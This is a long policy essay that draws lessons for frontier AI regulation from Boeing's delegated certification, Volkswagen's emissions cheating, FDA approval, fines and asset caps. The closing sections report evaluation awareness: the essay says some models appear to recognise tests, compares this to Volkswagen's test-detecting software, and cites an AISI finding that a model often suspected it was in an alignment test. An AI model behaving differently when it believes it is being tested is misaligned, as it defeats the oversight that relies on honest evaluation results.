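The case for giving regulators direct access is strong. English regulators learned the extent of sewage spills once the spills were monitored rather than guessed at, and Southern Water could hide its results because it controlled the samples. But officials on site must also be free to look where they want and understand what they find. Japan's inspectors were not fully free to do so, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the significance of the rust.

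A single mandate removes an obvious reason to go easy on firms. Japan and the United States each separated safety from promotion or revenue after a disaster. This shows that their governments blamed the combined roles, but it doesn't prove they were right. The NRC's narrower mandate did not stop its officials from worrying about FirstEnergy's costs, and it may have made them too cautious about new reactors. An AI regulator with a safety mandate might therefore also need some duty to consider the benefits that a restriction would delay.

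Secure funding matters because politicians can easily cut inspection when nothing seems to be going wrong. Compulsory company fees help, but they do not guarantee a good regulator. Ofwat is funded by these fees, yet it had serious failings, mainly in how it judged companies and used its powers.

The power to stop operations is useful only if officials can bear the consequences of using it. Closing one reactor is expensive, but other power stations can usually replace its electricity, while a water company's customers have no other supplier. An AI regulator could more easily halt one developer's training run than a service that hospitals, banks and governments depend on, so it would be in a stronger position if it acted before a model was widely used.

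These cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. The NRC had all four features at Davis-Besse, yet its staff agreed to let the plant keep running after they had drafted an order to shut it down.

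## What happens when firms test and certify their own products?

American nuclear officials misjudged Davis-Besse partly because they relied on what the plant's owner told them about its own inspections. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medicines also rely on what firms tell them about their own products. Testing a new airliner or drug takes years, and no government employs enough engineers or doctors to do it all, so the manufacturer runs most of the tests.

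AI developers also test their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-testing in other industries. Self-testing went badly at Boeing and Volkswagen, but has gone better in medicines, where companies run the trials and the regulator goes through the data itself.

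### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer's production system, and each finished plane. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's own employees do much of this work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best.

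The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an FAA-convened panel of aviation authorities reached many of the same conclusions about the plane's approval.

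The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA contact. Between 2005 and 2009 it moved to authorising whole companies. Boeing then chose and managed about 1,500 representatives of its own, who raised most concerns with the FAA through Boeing managers. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. One FAA employee described the agency as badly outmatched in meetings with Boeing.

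An engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how it handled close to a stall, when the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the plane's nose too high, MCAS tilted the small wing on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

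In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. A few months later, Boeing employees worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee acting as the FAA's representative approved the plan.

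The first version of MCAS could move the tail wing by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Test pilots then found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the tail wing by 2.5 degrees. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief pilot knew.

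MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In December 2015, a Boeing representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016, an employee wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down if its sensor failed. That month, an engineer asked whether it was a safety problem that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot might end up fighting it. Boeing did not pass this last concern to the FAA.

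Meanwhile, the FAA was giving Boeing more of the certification work. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it let Boeing approve both in the last few months before it certified the plane in March 2017. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers had warned that audits after approval were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

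On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, by name and as something new, and that FAA staff had watched the stronger version in test flights. The panel of authorities agreed that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But it found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents after the redesign, and that separate groups of officials had each received only part of the information. It believed that FAA engineers would probably have identified the danger if they had had all of it. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found no breach of the rules, so the rules had apparently allowed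 Boeing to withhold much of what it did.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about the risk of further crashes. In December 2018, its staff estimated that the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

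The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames regulatory capture. The original approval of MCAS is weak evidence for this because the officials involved lacked important facts, although the FAA had chosen to delegate so much. Two other cases the committee describes are better evidence. In both, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the larger 787.

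### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

A law enacted just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash required the FAA to make full use of delegation. Congress repealed those provisions in December 2020 (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The 2020 act also made it illegal for a manufacturer to put undue pressure on employees who represent the FAA, and stopped the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting certification deadlines.

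The act also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a "novel or unusual design feature" on a critical component, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The FAA must approve company representatives individually and can fine supervisors who interfere with them (AVweb, *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*). Under policies described in the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a manufacturer that changes an airliner's design must start by listing every new or altered system it knows of in one document. The policies also allow its representatives to speak to FAA officials at any time.

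These rules would have made MCAS much harder to obscure. But they still depend on someone recognising what is new, and Boeing's 2013 plan was meant to make a new function look like an old one.

More official scrutiny also takes time. The FAA approved a smaller version of the plane, the MAX-7, only in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments. Some of the wait was because Boeing had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

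On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at nearly 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that Boeing workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without its four bolts. Nobody had filed the required record, so no quality inspector checked the work. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* criticises the regulator, the FAA, because its inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated lapses of this kind.

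In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing every MAX's final safety certificate, so the FAA's own officials had passed this plane with four bolts missing. A regulator gains little by issuing certificates itself if it sees only the finished product and the firm's records. Afterwards the FAA increased its oversight of the factory and temporarily capped production at 38 planes a month (Michigan Public, 2025).

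From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all new planes of both types. Alternating was a sensible way to test delegation, because the planes came from the same factories under the same management. But it compared Boeing's final check only with the FAA's, which had itself failed to catch the missing bolts.

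### Airline safety under delegation

Delegation also has a long record of success. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year, with one passenger death in total. That record would be hard to explain if self-approval were simply a sham.

The figures make delegation look somewhat better than it is. They leave out both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign. Better pilot training and cockpit warning systems also contributed to the fall. And since airliners fly for decades, most of those flights used designs that the FAA had approved before it let Boeing manage its own representatives. The aircraft that Boeing developed under the newer system include the 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after battery fires, and the MAX. The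 record supports delegating routine work to engineers who answer to the regulator, but provides less evidence for letting a company run the whole process.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) independently checked carmakers' own tests, which the FAA had largely stopped doing with Boeing. Carmakers tested their exhaust emissions and submitted the results, and the EPA retested a sample of models in its own laboratory, but Volkswagen's diesels passed the EPA's tests as well as the company's.

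In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that tracked the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen's engineers had found that they could not design a diesel car that met the limit and that enough Americans would buy.

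The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed this fraud by accident. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted evidence to show European governments. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within it, which showed that the limit was achievable on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed the roller test at the California regulator's laboratory.

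The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled the cars for a software update that made little difference. California's officials kept testing. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after California and the EPA made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat on emissions tests.

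The EPA could have caught the fraud earlier. It owned portable equipment but used it mainly on trucks, because truck-engine makers had been caught with similar software in the 1990s. The European Commission's own scientists had reported high road emissions from diesel cars in 2011, and a European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for not looking for illegal software. European carmakers also chose and paid the firms that ran their official tests, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict, and the EU began to require road tests in 2017.

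### How the FDA approves medicines

American drug companies also test their own products, but by law they must show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. A new drug could then go on sale unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing the application, repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, few of them American. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

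A drug company designs, runs and pays for the trials of its own drugs. It must notify the FDA before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA can halt a trial. For the large final trials, the company normally decides in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the results, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. It then submits data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians redo the analysis. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the data with patients' medical records.

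An FDA reviewer who is unsure about a drug can therefore refuse it without the proof of danger that nuclear officials wanted at Davis-Besse. The AI Now Institute, which has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, considers control over market entry the main source of the agency's power. The FDA can also ban people from the industry for falsifying trial records. The agency does refuse drugs. Of 302 new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012, it approved half on the first attempt and about three-quarters eventually.

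One well-known weakness of the FDA's system is its reliance on company fees. Critics point to a 2022 estimate, cited by the AI Now Institute, that these fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. By the FDA's own figures, the share is that high for its drug programme but just under half for the whole agency. The agency negotiates the use of the fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines.

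Defenders reply that a company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. This does distinguish the FDA from Gujarat's auditors, who could lose a client by reporting honestly. The deadlines that came with the fees may matter more than the money. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though FDA staff disputed their data.

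Slow approval can kill people too, by keeping good drugs from patients. Before the fees began in 1992, the FDA commonly took about two years to review a drug, and the money paid for staff who made reviews much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew. If they are right, the fees did more good than harm. But most of a drug's development time goes on trials, which the FDA cannot shorten much without learning less about the drug.

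The FDA's oversight of drugs has been weaker after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and changes to labels. The agency also approves some drugs early, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. In 2011 it gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it grants early approval. Once a drug is on the market, however, the FDA has to make the case for removing it, and loses much of the leverage it had before approval.

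### When is self-testing safe enough?

A firm has a reason to pass its own products, so a regulator needs a good chance of catching false results. Suppose a firm submits 100 test results, five of them falsified. A regulator that repeats 20 of the tests at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. The regulator doesn't need to repeat every test, provided that being caught would seriously harm the firm.

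The calculation assumes that a repeated test would reveal the fraud. Volkswagen's cars would have passed all 100 repeats, because their software recognised the test. A regulator of any product that runs on software therefore needs to run some tests that the firm cannot foresee. This includes regulators of AI models, some of which already appear to suspect when someone is testing them. Drug regulators can manage without surprise trials because a pill's chemistry doesn't change during a trial.

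Repeating tests would not have solved the problem at Boeing, because the FAA never received the most important result. To find such results, officials need the firm's underlying records, including those of tests that went badly, and enough skilled staff to read them. The FDA comes closest to having both. The FAA had the legal right to keep responsibility for the MCAS safety analyses but delegated it to Boeing.

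Self-testing is also safer when a bad product quickly hurts the firm that made it. A crash grounds planes and frightens away customers, which helps explain why delegation in aviation worked well for so long. Volkswagen's customers could not notice the extra pollution, and the people who breathed it could not trace it to their neighbours' cars. A regulator has most reason to run its own tests when a faulty product would harm people who did not buy it, or when the harm would appear only years later.

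## Can penalties move a firm that can afford any fine?

Catching a firm that reported a false test result does little good if the penalty costs the firm less than it gained by cheating. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, so a $1 million fine would take the same share of its money as 76 cents would from a household with $100,000 in savings. But even a company that could easily pay a fine has no reason to break a rule if it expects to lose more than it gains.

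A penalty deters if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out this standard condition in 1968.

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a required safety test and launching a model early, and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000. If the law allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover, a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, but the expected cost is $300 million, which is still less than the gain. If the regulator raises its chance of detection to two in five, the expected cost rises to $600 million and the developer does better to run the test.

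Making the company hand over its $500 million gain would not be enough either, because it would still keep the money four times out of five. Even if it also had to pay the $1.5 billion fine, the expected cost at a one-in-five chance would be $400 million, still less than the gain.

Wealth matters indirectly, because a large company often has more to gain from a breach and can hire better lawyers to fight the penalty.

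### The penalties in AI laws

Three American states have set penalties for large frontier developers that break state safety laws, for example by failing to report a serious incident or to follow their own safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the limit under California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, gives the limits under New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same amounts for Illinois. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the EU's limit. California can also use its older Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* contains that law's penalty clause.

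| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at a one-in-five chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| Illinois's Public Act 104-0538 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million for a company with a turnover of $50 billion |
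| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $500 per violation |

In the example, fines under the state safety laws are far too small to offset the developer's gain. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, the fine would be a five-hundredth of the gain. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the developer would have to commit 2,500 separate violations before its expected fines equaled the $500 million gain.

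New York's limits were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53's maximum also fell from $10 million. These cuts made less difference than they seem to, because the expected cost of a $10 million fine would have been only $2 million.

From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees, so a company could treat this apparent licensing requirement as a small annual charge.

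The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 unsafe tests as a violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, after a judge counted a very large number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. The state's suit against OpenAI relies on the same $2,500 penalty, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants court orders and the surrender of profits.

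Only the EU's limit, 3% of turnover, grows with the company. In the example with a one-in-five chance, the fine needed was $2.5 billion, which the limit would exceed once turnover passed about $83 billion. But the actual fine could be lower. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

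Turnover is also a poor measure of what a young AI company stands to gain. Investors might value a developer with no products at tens of billions of dollars because they expect it to build the best model, but its maximum fine would be €15 million. It would not count as a large frontier developer in California or New York, which both set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

Becker's condition allows for other losses, such as lost customers, which can be much larger than the fine. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found in 2008 that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much value through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental rules, Karpoff and two other colleagues found almost no reputational loss. This is probably because false accounts hurt a company's own investors,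 while pollution, as with Volkswagen's diesels, mostly hurts outsiders. A developer that misled its customers might therefore suffer badly from exposure even under SB 53, but one that put outsiders at risk might not.

### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and accepted a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order not to do so again. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting outside apps collect data about users' friends. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the share that the EU AI Act allows.

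Facebook's share price rose by almost 2% on the day newspapers reported the deal. The company had already told investors to expect a fine of up to $5 billion, and they may have feared that the FTC would also restrict how it used data to sell advertising. The rise therefore does not mean that they thought the fine was trivial.

The settlement did require a new privacy committee on the board, regular certifications by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and checks by an outside assessor. Two of the five FTC commissioners still voted against it. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model alone and shielded its executives. The majority replied that the FTC would probably have won less after years in court.

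Chopra went on to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer lending. In *Reining in Repeat Offenders* (2022), he argued that dominant firms are unlikely to be caught breaking rules and regard government orders as a "cost of doing business". According to Graff's *CFPB Director Recommends "Structural Penalties" for Corporate Recidivists*, Chopra singled out Facebook as a company that had routinely violated the order against it.

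In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the newer order as well. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied. It did not ask for another fine. Meta denied the charges and challenged the FTC's authority in court.

The FTC's accusation suggests that $5 billion had not been enough, but nobody can observe what Facebook would have done without the fine. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. If so, the changes the FTC ordered have cost Meta more than the fine.

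### Fines and appeals in Europe

European law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of privacy rules and up to 10% for breaches of competition rules. The main difficulty has been getting these fines upheld within a reasonable time.

The European Commission began investigating how Google favoured its own shopping service in 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017. Google lost its final appeal in 2024. In the same month as that ruling, an EU court annulled a separate €1.49 billion fine over Google's advertising contracts because it found gaps in the Commission's analysis. The Commission also fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of that fine in 2024.

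Privacy cases have also been slow. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over such transfers in 2023 and ordered it to stop them. Less than two months later, a new EU-US agreement gave companies a legal way to continue the transfers.

Delay weakens deterrence even when the regulator eventually wins. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, an expected penalty of $600 million that arrives in ten years is worth about $278 million today. The developer in the example would then skip the test again. The EU AI Act partly offsets this for a fast-growing company because its maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding year.

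These cases also show why regulators are slow. A fine worth billions gives the company good reason to contest every point, so officials spend years preparing evidence that will survive an appeal. Google changed how it displayed shopping results in 2017, within months of the decision and long before the litigation ended, because it faced daily penalties if it did not. Rivals complained that the changes did little.

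### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted in 2016 that employees trying to meet sales targets had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve announced an unusual punishment in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. It could still take deposits and make loans.

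Wells Fargo's leaders expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of the year, but the asset cap lasted more than seven years. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) estimated that the cap had cost the bank about $4 billion in profit by August 2020. That estimate assumes Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors, which nobody can know. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the other large banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed.

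A fine gives a company no further reason to improve once it has paid. But Wells Fargo stood to gain more than $130 million for every month it shortened the cap, if the $4 billion loss was spread evenly over the first two and a half years. The Federal Reserve also did not have to work out how much the bank had earned from its misconduct, which a fine should exceed. Executives could not easily forget the cost, because investors asked about the cap every quarter. Bankers told Bloomberg that the cap was the harshest tool regulators had, short of closing a bank.

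The Regulatory Review's *Seeking Structural Remedies for Corporate Recidivists* (2022) likewise argues that the cap did more than a $100 million fine to get the bank's attention. The cap did not bring quick results, though. The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's first reform plan and, two and a half years into the cap, was still waiting for an acceptable one. Outsiders could not judge progress because the detailed requirements were confidential. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that some analysts had given up predicting when the cap would end.

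The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). This is reasonable evidence that the bank had improved, though the Federal Reserve was judging the success of its own order. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) notes that less than a year before the cap was lifted, the bank had reached an agreement with another regulator over weak controls on money laundering. In October 2024, regulators put a $434 billion cap on TD Bank's American retail business after money-laundering investigations, so they evidently thought the method worth repeating.

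The public bore some of the harm from the cap. When the pandemic began in 2020, Wells Fargo struggled to meet companies' demand for finance and had to turn away some deposits. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, told Muccigrosso that it had caused Wells Fargo to lose deposits equal to 2.2% of all bank deposits. The bank had kept households' deposits and given up those of larger businesses, many of which went to regional banks. Business deposits often exceed the federal insurance limit, as most did at Silicon Valley Bank, so the cap may have made some other banks more fragile.

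### The cap on Boeing

In January 2024, after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month. The limit threatened Boeing's income directly because planemakers receive most of a customer's payment on delivery, as Shepardson and Catchpole explain, and Boeing was already losing money and deep in debt. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after extensive reviews of the production lines, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says* reports a second increase in 2026.

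Raising the production limit in steps let the FAA check quality at one rate before allowing the next. Boeing could return to full production only by satisfying inspectors, so the limit countered the pressure to hurry that had worried the FAA.

It is hard to say how much the cap itself achieved. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025) notes that output in 2024 was well below 38 a month because of investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks. For much of that year, Boeing could not have built more planes even without the cap. The cap's effect on travellers is hard to estimate for the same reason. Southwest Airlines stopped flying to four airports in 2024 and blamed late deliveries from Boeing, but the cap cannot have caused many of the delays, because Boeing's output was below it.

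### Firms the government needs

In April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened the cap on Wells Fargo so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses. Dodd Frank Update reported that loans under two federal relief programmes no longer counted towards the limit. The exception was probably sensible, and the rest of the cap stayed in place for another five years. But a company that expects such exceptions has less to fear from a restriction, especially if the government would turn to it in an emergency.

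Officials also fear destroying a firm by accident. In 2002 prosecutors convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. *CFPB Director Announces Focus on "Reigning in Repeat Offenders"* (Bishop, 2022) reports a speech in which Chopra complained about the opposite error, where large firms become "too big to jail". One of his examples was the American securities regulator, which repeatedly waived rules that would have barred misbehaving financial firms from certain kinds of business.

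Boeing is a major defence contractor and the only US maker of large airliners. In 2024 it agreed to plead guilty to defrauding the FAA over the 737 MAX, and a conviction could have endangered its government contracts. A judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the Justice Department dropped the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The department called the outcome fair and said it avoided the risk of losing at trial. Some of the victims' families said it let the company buy its way out of prosecution. The FAA's production cap remained in force throughout.

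A foreign government may also protect its companies. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened to retaliate with trade measures. European officials would have to expect a similar threat if they acted against an American AI developer.

The penalty clauses in the three states' AI laws allow only monetary penalties. The European Commission can also restrict models' access to the European market, a power it has had since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Withdrawing a widely used model would be hard for the same reason as shutting down a water company. But a limit based on the Wells Fargo cap would leave existing services running and only stop the developer from releasing a more capable model until it had fixed the fault. Customers would only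 have to wait for improvements, though a government that wanted the new model for its own defence might find even that delay unacceptable.

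## How far do lessons from other industries apply to frontier AI?

A limit on an AI developer's new releases, like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, works only if officials can tell when the company has fixed the fault. Even the Federal Reserve, with its long experience of banks, took more than seven years to conclude that Wells Fargo had done so. An AI regulator would have to judge a technology that changes faster than banking and that even its makers don't fully understand. But it would also have some advantages that bank examiners and water inspectors lack.

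### How fast the technology changes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year and would have almost quadrupled in the seven months that officials spent on an enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

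METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, because METR's estimates of how long people need for each task are uncertain. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

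Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. The forecast task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

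Even with these qualifications, the pace of change is a serious problem for a regulator that relies on detailed technical rules or a single approval, because test results go out of date when the next model arrives. The pace matters less for duties that don't depend on the techniques developers use, such as reporting accidents, keeping records and letting officials in. Bank supervisors have coped with new financial products partly because the law lets them stop "unsafe" practices that no rule lists.

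### No agreed measure of safety

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged by combining the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a fault that requires emergency cooling occurs once in ten years, and the main and backup pumps each fail to start one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses its cooling once in 100,000 years. The method works because engineers have records of how often pumps fail and know how the parts fit together.

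Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that people write an aircraft autopilot's code and can trace a failure back to it, whereas automated training produces a model's workings, which humans can't yet interpret. Drug companies know from established science which risks to look for and how to analyse a trial. AI developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and Hadfield calls current methods largely ad hoc.

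Oversight is less exact without a measure of risk, but other regulators worked without one for a long time. American officials had been licensing commercial reactors for well over a decade before the first full probabilistic study of reactor risk appeared in 1975. They had examined national banks for more than a century before setting numerical minimum ratios of capital to assets in 1981. The measures could also mislead. Silicon Valley Bank reported plenty of capital before it failed, and at Fukushima one tsunami knocked out main and backup systems that engineers had treated as separate.

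Until a measure exists, an AI regulator would have to rely more on its opinion of how careful a company is, which the company can dispute more easily than a number. Officials at Davis-Besse backed down partly because they could not prove the danger.

An agreed measure would create a new problem, because developers would train their models to score well on it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which developers compete on test scores. Keeping the test questions secret brought most scores closer to user satisfaction but moved a few further from it. This is only a hypothesis about real markets, but it suggests that secrecy alone won't stop developers from gaming a test.

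### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

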